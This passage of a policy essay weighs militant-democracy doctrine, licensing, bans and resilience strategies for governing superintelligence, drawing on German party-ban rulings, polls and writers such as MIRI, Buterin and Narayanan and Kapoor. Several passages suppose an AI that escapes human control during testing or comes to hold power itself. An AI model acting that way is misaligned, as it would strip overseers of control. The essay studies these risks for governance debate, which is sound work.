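The usual name for this defence, militant democracy, comes from Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who emigrated to the United States after the Nazis took power. It means legally restricting groups that would use a democracy's freedoms to abolish it. In 1935 Loewenstein wrote that nobody could blame a democracy for using "a modicum of the coercion that autocracy will not hesitate to apply". He made the full case in a two-part article in 1937, arguing that fascists won support by stirring up emotions and that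 democracies could not beat them at that, so they had to use the law. He listed measures that European countries had already adopted, such as bans on party uniforms and private militias.

Schupmann, in *Otto Kirchheimer on Militant Democracy*, contrasts a coup, which is illegal from the start, with a "legal revolution", in which elected politicians use valid laws to dismantle the constitution. Ordinary criminal law covers the coup, while militant democracy is for enemies who might not break any law until it is too late to stop them. A company building a dangerous AI might not break one either.

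The American philosopher John Rawls proposed a narrower rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the encyclopedia entry *Paradox of tolerance*, he held that a just society should generally tolerate the intolerant and act against them only when they pose a concrete threat to liberty and stability. Rawls agreed that an intolerant sect has no right to complain when others restrict it, but he didn't think this alone justified the restriction. He also wanted the evidence of danger to rest on ordinary observation and common sense, so that everyone could accept it. Forecasts about superintelligence don't easily meet that standard, because experts who look at the same evidence disagree.

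Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist who had drafted much of his country's constitution, rejected the idea. In 1932, with the Nazis close to power, he wrote that a democracy that asserts itself against the will of the majority "has stopped being a democracy". He argued that its supporters should not resort to dictatorship to save it: "One has to remain faithful to one's flag, even when the ship is sinking." He held the same view after the war, although the Nazis had persecuted him for his Jewish origins.

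Baume and Ragazzoni (2026), in *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy*, trace this refusal mainly to Kelsen's belief that human judgments are fallible. If nobody can prove which political values are correct, the majority should decide, and the minority must have a real chance of becoming the majority later. Kelsen thought a democracy could forbid the use of force but not the peaceful expression of antidemocratic opinions, though he admitted that it could be hard to distinguish spreading ideas from preparing a coup. Baume and Ragazzoni think the distinction between speech and action may be untenable, which would weaken his position considerably.

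Kelsen's argument is a weaker objection to controls on AI than it first appears. He objected to overriding the majority, which a parliament doesn't do when it votes to stop an AI company. His objection would apply if a government halted AI research that most of its citizens wanted, or if two superpowers imposed a ban on countries whose voters had rejected it. He also consoled himself with the hope that liberty, having sunk, would rise again more passionately, but human extinction would leave nobody to revive it.

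### Germany's party bans

West Germany wrote militant democracy into its constitution. Under Article 21 of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), a party is unconstitutional if its aims or its adherents' behaviour show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order", or to endanger the country's existence. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can decide this. Until it rules a party unconstitutional, officials may not act against the party's existence, however hostile it is to democracy.

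The Communist Party of Germany (KPD) won 5.7 percent of the vote in the first West German election, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Communists banned!*. The government applied for a ban in 1951. By the time the ban came, on August 17, 1956, the party had lost all its seats in the national parliament. The Federal Constitutional Court (1956) held that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future. The court insisted that it was not trying Marxism-Leninism as a political philosophy, but it dissolved the party, confiscated its assets and prohibited successor organizations. The European Commission of Human Rights upheld the ban a year later, according to Wikipedia's *Communist Party of Germany v. the Federal Republic of Germany*.

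The Federal Constitutional Court abandoned that rule in 2017, when it considered whether to ban the National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD). The party wanted an authoritarian state for ethnic Germans, and the judges found that its program violated human dignity and resembled National Socialism, but they unanimously refused to ban it. The *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* called a party ban the "sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one" that a democracy has against an organized enemy. A ban now requires "specific and weighty indications" that the party's success is at least possible, a test lawyers call potentiality.

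The NPD did not meet the court's test for a ban. In more than fifty years it had never established itself permanently in a state parliament. It had won 1.3 percent of the vote in the 2013 national election and held one seat in the European Parliament. The court's summary, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), also mentions that the party had fewer than 6,000 members, or about one German in 14,000. Its members intimidated people and had come to dominate the tiny village of Jamel, but the judges left such behaviour to the police and the criminal courts.

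The new test still allows a government to act early. The judges did not require the danger to be specific or a party's success to be probable, because the purpose of Article 21 is to stop such dangers from arising. They cited the European Court of Human Rights, which has ruled that a state need not wait until an antidemocratic party has taken power and started to carry out its program. They also had the Nazis' rise in mind, since a ban might have come too late once the destruction of German democracy looked probable.

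Germany has since amended Article 21 to let the court cut off a party's public funding without dissolving it. In January 2024 the court did this to the NPD, which had renamed itself Die Heimat.

### Who would be the intolerant party?

Verfassungsblog (2026) reports that many democracies are again turning to legal tools like Germany's. Scholars have broadened the doctrine of militant democracy so much that Bourne and Rijpkema see a risk of "concept stretching", and applying it to AI stretches it further.

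Writers who discuss AI and threats to democracy mostly worry about people who would use AI to take or keep power. *The Open Future and Its Enemies* (Pfeffer, Pfeffer and Nemitz, 2026), whose title adapts Popper's, argues that very rich companies allied with very powerful states could establish an AI dictatorship without any superintelligence. It calls for democracies to respond with regulation. In Gultasli's interview *Tom Davidson*, Davidson warns that advanced AI could concentrate political, corporate and military power to an unprecedented degree. Simon, in *Old Ghosts in the Age of AI*, mentions militant democracy by name, but as an earlier example of how liberal principles erode. The rest of this comparison extrapolates from the German cases to developers who might destroy a society by accident, a position that these writers do not hold.

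The doctrine of militant democracy would easily cover somebody who planned to seize power with AI. He would intend to abolish other people's freedom, and if he succeeded, they might never be able to vote him out. A court could treat his organization much like a party with the same plan.

Militant democracy is a poor fit for a company that might build an uncontrollable AI by mistake. Article 21 covers parties that "seek" to destroy the democratic order, which the judges took to mean working actively and systematically towards that end. Most AI developers want to sell useful products or cure diseases. Their leaders may be reckless, but they answer critics with blog posts rather than violence. Some of them say publicly that their technology could kill everyone, which makes them more blameworthy if it does but doesn't make extinction their aim.

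Governments already regulate dangerous activities that people carry on with good intentions. For example, they license nuclear power plants without treating the operators as enemies of the constitution. Licensing is a better model than militant democracy for dealing with accidental harm, and it requires no proof of a hostile motive. Militant democracy adds something to licensing only if a developer refuses to obey the law, especially if it hides a forbidden project or defends it by force.

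A laboratory that planned a pivotal act would fit Popper's description of the intolerant better than a merely careless one would, because it would have given up on persuading its rivals and would intend to stop them by force, without legal authority. The German judges counted the state's monopoly on force as part of the democratic order that Article 21 protects. A government could therefore invoke militant democracy against people who hoped to save the world from unsafe AI.

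Any restriction has to apply to the people who would build a misaligned superintelligence, before they build it. The AI itself might seem the obvious candidate for restriction because argument might not move it, but nobody can expect it to obey a court order.

### What would count as an attack

Kelsen and the German judges did agree that a state should not punish people for their opinions. The judges wrote that a party had to actually fight against the democratic order, not just profess its aims, before it could be banned. They added that isolated remarks by ordinary members didn't count unless the party approved or condoned them.

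For AI, an essay arguing that superintelligence should replace humanity would be an opinion, while a secret training run far above a legal limit, or a refusal to let inspectors into a data center, might be an attack. One engineer's reckless post would not be grounds for closing a company, but written orders from its executives to hide chips might be.

Research is harder to classify, because a paper on a more efficient way to train AI contributes to science but may also bring a dangerous AI closer. The doctrine offers little support for MIRI's proposal to forbid people from publishing or teaching such work, since the link between one paper and a catastrophe depends on what many other people do next. It would better support stopping a team that was using the research in a prohibited training run.

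### What a court would need to know

The potentiality test works well for judging whether an AI project could succeed. The German judges looked at membership, money, organization, alliances and election results. A court considering an AI project could look at its chips, electricity supply, staff, past models and funding. A hobbyist who announced plans to build a godlike AI on a gaming computer would, like the NPD, be too weak to justify a ban, but a company with 100,000 advanced chips would not.

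The test does not settle whether success would be a disaster. The judges in the NPD case had no need to ask, because Germany had already lived under National Socialism. With AI, people disagree about this question most. If a court required only that a developer might succeed and that success might be disastrous, it could ban almost every leading developer. A fair rule would accept some uncertainty about whether a project could reach its goal but require stronger evidence that the result would be dangerous, such as earlier models from the project escaping control during testing.

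In Germany, an applicant seeking to ban a party has to prove the party's real aims from its program, publications and leaders' speeches. MIRI's draft treaty would make proof much easier, because governments could presume intent from a breach of the computing limits.

German judges also care where evidence comes from. *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* (2018) recounts that an earlier attempt to ban the NPD failed on procedural grounds in 2003. The state had informants in the party's leadership, so nobody could be sure how much of the party's behaviour was its own. In the second case, the government had to show that it had withdrawn them and had not spied on the party's legal strategy. Some of the methods Scher lists for policing AI research would raise a similar problem, because an undercover officer who offers scientists jobs in a fake secret project may induce an offence that would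 not otherwise have happened.

### Who would judge

Under Article 21, judges decide before the government may act. The MIRI draft would have its two-country council review military strikes only after they happen. It includes no independent court to hear the accused project's case before a strike, and no existing world court could compel the United States or China to wait for its ruling.

The German procedure is slow, which is a serious drawback for AI. The KPD case took about five years, and the second NPD case took a little over three. In the time the second NPD case took, the computing needed to train an equally capable AI would fall about thirtyfold at the threefold yearly rate that MIRI's drafters use. A court would therefore need the power to suspend a training run for a few weeks while it heard the evidence. The developer could resume the run if the court rejected the case, so a mistaken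 suspension would be far easier to correct than the mistaken bombing of a data center.

Judges can also fail to prevent abuse. The political theorists Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman argue that any line between friends and enemies of democracy is partly arbitrary, and that those who draw it can use it to exclude ordinary rivals. Baume and Ragazzoni answer that voters can sometimes draw such lines democratically, as the Swiss did in 2020 when they extended their antiracism law to cover sexual orientation. But they take the danger of misuse seriously, citing West Germany's *Berufsverbot*, a policy that disqualified people with far-left sympathies from the civil service. The European Court of Human Rights has also ruled against several party bans in Turkey, noting in some cases that the party had no real chance of changing the country.

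A power to ban AI projects would tempt governments in the same way. Officials might protect a domestic company by calling its foreign competitor dangerous, or shut down a free model because dissidents used it. Established companies might welcome rules that treated every newcomer as a threat. The Loop's *Democratising militant democracy?* similarly criticises the doctrine in general for favouring existing institutions and tending to repress radical change.

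### From licenses to freedom tags

Militant democracy can support a law that lets a court close a particular AI project, based on evidence about that project and after hearing its defence. The court would be sensible to copy Germany's milder remedy and cut off the project's supply of new chips or cloud computing before dissolving the company. The order should expire unless the government proves its case again, since new safety methods may have been developed in the meantime.

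Licensing is easier to justify and hardly needs the doctrine. California's 2025 law, SB 53, already requires transparency, safety measures and accountability from certain developers of the most advanced AI, according to *Guarding Democracy in the Age of AI* (2026), from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics. Licensing would go further by requiring developers to get permission before a large training run. Popper would probably have preferred this to giving officials a general power to intervene. According to UCL Press' *The Open Society*, he favoured legal checks on what people may do over direct state intervention, which he thought likely to increase the state's power.

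The table compares these measures with a German party ban and with the more drastic proposals:

| Measure | Whom it restricts | What sets it off | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| German party ban | One party | Systematic acts that might succeed | A constitutional court, beforehand |
| License for large training runs | Developers above a set size | A plan to exceed the limit | A regulator, with appeal to a court |
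| Court order against an AI project | One organization | Evidence that the project is dangerous and able to succeed | A court, with a short suspension if necessary |
| MIRI's research restrictions | Researchers in restricted fields | The subject of their work | Officials |
| Pivotal act | All rival developers | Their ability to build advanced AI | The laboratory that carries it out |
| Freedom tag | Everyone | Nothing they have done | Whoever runs the system |

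The freedom tag itself treats everyone alike and does not single out enemies in advance, so a defender could call it fairer than a party ban. But the officers watching the video would still have to decide whom to investigate. Nearly everyone wearing a tag would be willing to argue, obey the law and live peacefully with other people, so Popper's note gives no reason to restrict them.

Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, would qualify as enemies of an open society, but nobody knows who they are. A political party has to recruit members and campaign in public, so judges can read its program and count its votes, but someone planning a massacre in a garage does none of this. Militant democracy offers a way to deal with enemies who have already been identified, whereas the officers in Bostrom's Panopticon would watch the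 whole population to find them.

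## Whether the AI race is itself the coercive project

Bostrom's surveillance system would burden billions of people who had done nothing to deserve it. Some critics make a similar complaint about the companies building advanced AI. They argue that a few executives are putting everyone through a vast and dangerous change for the sake of a promised future. On this view, Popper's criticism of utopians applies to the companies and supports the people trying to stop the race.

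### Building without asking

Torres, who had earlier accused longtermists of reasoning that could excuse almost anything, criticized AI developers in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* in September 2026. Torres complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted chatbots, let alone machines that the companies' own leaders say might destroy humanity. In 2016 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a governance board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. Torres says OpenAI never carried out the plan, and that its board now consists mostly of current and former executives, plus a retired general and a computer scientist.

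Torres calls the AI race "a form of tyranny". The companies promise that democracy will flourish once superintelligence exists, but voters get no say in whether anyone should build it. As with Berlin's omelette, people are harmed now and may never see the benefit. Torres also believes the executives are driven by the hope of becoming digital beings, which would leave ordinary humans out of the utopia.

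In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, offers profit as a simpler explanation. He thinks executives present superintelligence as inevitable so that nobody asks whether to build it, and that they also make themselves look indispensable by warning of extinction. He points to November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman over concerns about his candor. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while board members resigned.

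If O'Sullivan is right about the motive, much of the charge of utopianism fails, because a company seeking profit has no ideal society to impose. The complaint about consent still applies, since a profit motive makes bystanders no safer. Hayek's argument about planning also fits the race badly as long as several companies compete for customers, though it would fit much better if one of them won.

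O'Sullivan's essay treats superintelligence as speculative, a view that is harder to defend now. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

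Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, takes the danger literally. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Three months later, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

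Campaigners are pursuing a ban on superintelligent AI through legislatures. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain. More than 70 British lawmakers asked Andy Burnham to back the British bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The refusal counts somewhat in the campaigners' favor, because they asked elected politicians for permission and didn't get it, whereas a company can start its next training run without asking.

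### What the public has said

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technology, organized a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". MIRI reports that tens of thousands of people signed it. One signatory, Johnnie Moore, wanted AI tools that cure diseases but not machines "that nobody knows how to control", according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The statement makes consent a separate condition from safety, so a superintelligence that every scientist trusted would still need public support.

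Polls, unlike a petition, can show what most people think. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans also said it was advancing too quickly.

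Americans have grown warier of AI even as they use it more. In March, more of them than before said that AI did more harm than good in their daily lives and in education, and seven in ten thought it would cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Torres thinks the public would probably end the whole enterprise if it could vote on building ever more powerful AI, but the polls don't show this. People who think AI is moving too fast may only want it to move more slowly, and about half of the AP-NORC respondents considered it highly important for the government to promote innovation. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, but 37 percent felt both equally. All these respondents were American, and Americans are about 4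 percent of the world's population. Still, the results make it very hard for a company to say that the public has approved the present pace.

### The companies' own doubts

Some AI developers share the public's worry. Samuel Marks, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and that senior employees tend to be more concerned. Newport quotes this in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People* and objects that the developers keep building the technology anyway. One of Marks's colleagues thought Anthropic was trying its best but admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

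Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of the companies developing the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that government regulation can catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed limits on how governments use AI. He thinks democracies should use it for national defense but never for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* (January 2026). His main worry about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button". These limits would restrain governments that already had powerful AI but wouldn't stop companies from building it.

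A slowdown would bring the work closer to Popper's piecemeal engineering, since developers would have more time to learn from each model before building the next. It would do little for consent if the companies set the pace themselves. They also have a commercial reason to want a truce. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, suspects that the American giants want to stop fighting one another and get protection from China, and have found a story that would let them do both. He may be right about the motive, but a slowdown that suits the companies could still make everyone safer. An outside regulator would be better placed than the companies to judge whether it had.

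### Products and commands

One reply to Torres is that selling a product is different from commanding people. A government can arrest someone for training a forbidden model, but OpenAI can't arrest someone for ignoring ChatGPT. Torres's standard for consent also requires people of every nation, religion and class to take part in the design from the start, which would have ruled out the printing press and nearly every other invention.

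The distinction works well for an ordinary chatbot, but it doesn't cover a product that might kill people who never bought it. Torres imagines a fertilizer company in Toronto announcing that its new compound might detonate and kill everyone in North America. The company would give nobody orders, so "tyranny" is a poor word for what it does, but the authorities would still rush to stop it. It would be endangering people without their permission, which governments already forbid in many other industries.

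Torres overstates how far the developers have admitted to this, saying that Amodei gives a 25 percent chance that his technology will kill everyone. MIRI quotes him as giving a 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include disasters that most people survive. Even a 10 percent chance would be an extraordinary risk for a company to impose on strangers.

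Defenders of the companies can also point out that customers choose AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that daily personal use among American adults rose from 14 to 21 percent between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it fell from 51 to 38 percent. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly one adult in four was using chatbots every day in 2026. People are buying something they find useful, and a ban that took away existing tools would override their choice, though MIRI's draft treaty would let them keep using current models.

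But somebody who asks a chatbot for a recipe hasn't agreed to the creation of a superintelligence, just as an airline passenger hasn't agreed to the development of bombers. Some users also have little choice, because their employers require them to use AI. If companies keep their strongest models for internal use, customers will have even less influence, because they won't be able to boycott those models.

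Supporters of a ban also have a problem with consent, because a person who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast hasn't agreed to let inspectors question scientists or scan everyone's messages. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favored a careful approach to AI, but no choice of overseer had majority support: 28 percent wanted the industry to oversee it, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president.

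### Ten people or two governments

MIRI considers the race a greater authoritarian danger than its own treaty because so few people might control the result. MIRI expects that if a private company built a superintelligence that did what its owners wanted, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control it. They might gain such an economic or military advantage that nobody could ever remove them.

MIRI doesn't show how it reached that number, and the 2023 fight at OpenAI suggests the number is too low for a company today. Altman got his job back because his staff and the company's largest investor wanted him there, so he depended on hundreds of people. An executive whose AI could do the employees' work would depend on far fewer. The estimate also covers only a superintelligence that someone can control, and MIRI thinks developers are not on track to build one.

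A ban would give power to different people. Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, asked how anyone could prove a superintelligence safe without first building it. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he expects a ban would require an officially approved place to build one, run by a consortium of governments that already have armies and police. Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". His prediction is plausible, because MIRI includes a globally monitored development project among its suggested conditions for ending the ban.

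| Course | Who would hold the most power | What might restrain them |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a superintelligence it can control | Perhaps one to ten people, by MIRI's estimate | Staff, rivals and governments, until the AI surpasses them |
| A company builds one it cannot control | The AI | Probably nothing |
| One country bans it by law | That country's regulators | Courts and elections, in a democracy |
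| The United States and China enforce MIRI's treaty | The two governments | Each other's veto |
| Governments build it together | The consortium | Disagreement among its members |

The comparison also has to include what happens when a ban ends. Let *T* be the chance that the race leads to permanent rule by a few people. Let *t* be the chance that the officials who enforce a ban become permanent rulers themselves, and *u* the chance that somebody else takes permanent control after the ban ends. The ban lowers the danger of permanent rule only if

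*t* + (1 − *t*) × *u* < *T*

Suppose, for illustration, that *T* is 10 percent and *t* is 3 percent. The ban then reduces the risk of tyranny if *u* is below about 7.2 percent. If governments did nothing useful with the extra time and *u* were still 10 percent, the total risk would be 12.7 percent, higher than without the ban. The ban might still be worth having because it prevented extinction, but its supporters couldn't also recommend it as protection against tyranny. MIRI answers that a halt would give governments time to set up institutions able to control superintelligence. The argument about concentrated power therefore depends on whether governments would use the time to do so.

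A slower race might gain some of that time with less enforcement. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes a plan by six writers, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. They list concentrated power in countries and companies among the dangers.

### Who has to prove what

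People who defend freedom usually say that anyone who wants to restrict others must justify it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei accepts this for governments. He argues that state action should be as surgical as possible because it may "coerce unwilling actors who are skeptical of these risks", and the skeptics may be right. The same reasoning applies to his own company, Anthropic, because training a more powerful model exposes unwilling people to risks they believe are real, and they may be right too.

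Restricting AI companies and leaving them alone both impose something on people who object. If nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be safe, letting the companies build one is also a decision about other people's lives. Neither side can therefore win by pointing out that the other hasn't proved its case.

One proposal is to regulate AI like medicine. In *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, an account of his debate with Ball, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that companies should have to show with numbers that a system won't escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons. He points out that American regulators make drug manufacturers run trials rather than listing every harmful drug in advance. O'Sullivan likewise suggests that developers might have to demonstrate safety before deployment.

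The analogy is good for today's models but weaker for a superintelligence. A drug company can begin with a few consenting volunteers, but nobody can test an uncontrollable superintelligence on volunteers alone. If Ball is right that proof requires building a superintelligence, a demand for proof amounts to a ban with no end date. That may still be the right policy, but its supporters should defend it as a ban.

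Governments can also set themselves too low a burden of proof. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy an AI with even one trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason points out that one listed trait is the ability to automate AI research, and that the sponsors say today's models can already do this. Read literally, the bill might criminalize keeping a copy of such a model, even without evidence that the model was dangerous.

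A fairer rule would make everyone justify each burden they want to place on others, with stronger evidence the more people it affects and the harder it is to undo. A company would have to show that its next large training run was acceptably safe before starting. If it couldn't, a regulator would have good grounds to stop the run, but not to interview scientists elsewhere or put cameras on the public. Anyone who wanted those powers would have to make a separate case for them.

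## Resilience and distributed defence instead of central control

Some writers share at least part of the fear behind the proposed bans and surveillance systems but would not trust anyone with the power to run them. They would rather help many separate people and institutions withstand attacks and accidents. Hospitals would repair their software, DNA companies would check their customers, and schools would filter their air. If enough of them did this well, governments would have much less reason to watch everybody or decide what scientists may study.

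### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued for this approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard AI as a powerful technology that people can control, as they have controlled others. They consider catastrophe from misaligned AI by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and worry more about people who use AI for their own ends.

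Developers train AI models to refuse harmful requests, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think this can be the main defence, because a model often lacks the context to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A criminal trying to trick an employee into giving up a password might ask an AI to summarize her public profiles and write her a persuasive email, but a marketing department might ask for the same things. The main protection therefore has to come from email filters, secure browsers and operating systems, and staff who know what a fake message looks like. For biological weapons, it has to come from the companies that sell the materials.

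Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which they define, following two legal scholars, as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They reject nonproliferation, which would limit how many people can get powerful AI through licenses, export controls or a ban on publishing models. They argue that the know-how is already widespread and costs keep falling, so governments could keep AI scarce only by making the controls steadily harsher. Scarcity also creates fragility, because if everyone relies on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms once spread through the world's Windows machines.

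Their other argument resembles Berlin's pluralism. They think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject, such as the belief that superintelligence will kill everyone. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still support resilience measures such as better hospital software.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their measures could backfire. Publishing AI models and having several competing regulators would spread power and help defenders, but might also make a superintelligence harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and change course if necessary. Reversing course may not be possible with published models, since nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

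The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, argues that a measure needs more justification if it responds to harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. MIRI's research restrictions would need a lot of justification, since they would aim to prevent something that has never happened and would burden scientists who had harmed nobody.

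Kapoor and Narayanan are less confident about the transition in their 2026 essay. They expect real danger to schools, hospitals and power grids, and accept that restricting access to the most advanced models may give defenders time to prepare. But they think it would give them a few months at most, because openly published models soon catch up.

They also say that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. MIRI would answer that advanced chips are such a bottleneck, because very few factories make them. Moreover, the lag is a few months when companies can legally train and publish powerful models, and a ban that worked would presumably lengthen it. The argument is therefore stronger against half-measures such as export controls than against a worldwide limit on training.

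Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience is politically difficult. A president can restrict a company with one order, but protecting thousands of hospitals and water plants takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and the American government has a poor record on all three. They warn that governments that neglect resilience may later be forced into harsher and less effective controls.

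### Technology that favors defenders

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants inventors to provide much of the defence against AI risk. He set out his position in "My techno-optimism", an essay that, according to Fortune (2023), responded to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, developed it into a program of "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He argues that people should speed up technology that protects more than it destroys, provided that it doesn't depend on a central authority. Bostrom also wants protective technology to come first, but Buterin explicitly rejects Bostrom's "freedom tag".

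He thinks defence and liberty support each other. Where attacking is easy, people fight until the strongest party rules, or they submit to somebody who promises protection and never leaves. Small communities can look after themselves where defending is easy, as the Swiss have. He adds that the danger often comes from the centre. Governments funded research on making viruses more dangerous, which he thinks may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air.

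Buterin illustrates the program with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Laboratories identify the virus, and within a day people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from public instructions. Most people do nothing, because their buildings already filter the air. About 60 percent put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. The disease is gone within two months.

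The arithmetic of epidemics makes this less fanciful than it sounds. Suppose each infected person would normally infect *B* others. Filters prevent a fraction *f* of those infections, and a fraction *p* of people take precautions that prevent a fraction *e* of the infections they would otherwise cause. Each case then leads to

*B* × (1 − *f*) × (1 − *p* × *e*)

new ones. With *B* = 4, *f* = 0.6, *p* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.7, the result is about 0.93. Because it is below 1, the outbreak shrinks, even though four people in ten ignored the advice. These values are only an illustration, but they show why nobody needs to force the last reluctant person to comply. Bostrom's Panopticon, by contrast, could not afford to miss anyone.

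For misinformation, Buterin likes Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts. For software, he favors formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification says, though such a proof can't help if the specification is wrong. Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* reported in May 2026 that he expects AI to make these proofs much more useful for security.

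The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that building these defences might take half a century, while superintelligence might be a few years away. He prefers to respond with legal liability, including for anyone whose poorly secured equipment an AI hijacks to do catastrophic harm. If he became convinced that stronger measures were needed, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover every chip in the world, so no government could exempt its army. This matters to Buterin because he thinks armies are the most likely to cause a disaster.

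Any of the three bodies could halt the world's AI data centers by refusing to sign, which is a lot of central power for a program built on decentralization. Unlike MIRI's treaty, though, the proposal leaves home computers and researchers alone, and Buterin treats it as a stopgap because he expects a laptop to be able to do what a supercomputer did five years earlier. At the threefold yearly rate that MIRI uses, better training methods would make up for a 90 percent cut in computing power after about two years and a 99 percent cut after about four.

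### Antidotes and world government

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok goes further in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022). He argues that even if Bostrom is right about black balls (inventions that destroy civilization by default), the best protection is usually more freedom and faster progress. He places himself in the tradition of the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that people can solve their problems as long as they remain free to create new knowledge.

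Tabarrok's main idea is that dangerous inventions have antidotes. Vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could defeat an engineered virus without anybody watching the person who made it. Even easily made nuclear bombs would do less damage if people lived farther apart in tougher buildings. The outcome depends on the order in which inventions arrive. If an urn contains two balls, a danger and its antidote, drawing one at a time gives an even chance of getting the danger first, but drawing both at once ensures that the antidote comes with it.

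The trick works less well in a bigger urn. If *N* inventions arrive in random order, in equal batches of *k*, the chance that a particular antidote arrives before its danger or together with it is

1/2 + (*k* − 1) / (2 × (*N* − 1))

If 100 inventions arrive one at a time, the chance that the antidote to a danger comes in time is 50 percent. The chance rises to only about 55 percent if they arrive ten at a time, and to about 75 percent if they arrive fifty at a time. With three separate dangers and inventions arriving one at a time, the chance that all three antidotes come in time is one in eight. Inventing more things at once is therefore a weak defence unless researchers can tell which antidotes to look for.

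Tabarrok's argument about speed is better. Suppose a danger appears twenty years before its antidote, and each of those years carries a 5 percent chance of disaster. The total chance is about 64 percent. If all research went twice as fast, the gap would last ten years and the chance would fall to 40 percent. But an antidote doesn't protect anyone until people have made and distributed it, and a vaccine has to reach billions of people to counter a virus that a murderer needs to release only once.

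Tabarrok thinks a world government strong enough to stop every black ball would increase the total danger. It would have to crush dissent to stay in power, and states have a terrible record of mass killing. By his figures, the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 percent of Cambodians, a larger share than the 15 percent of humanity whose deaths Bostrom counts as devastation. Such a government would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself. Bostrom mentions that it might keep nuclear weapons in case somebody tried to break away, and the Panopticon would need an extremely powerful AI. Officials might also suppress antidotes, because new inventions can create rivals.

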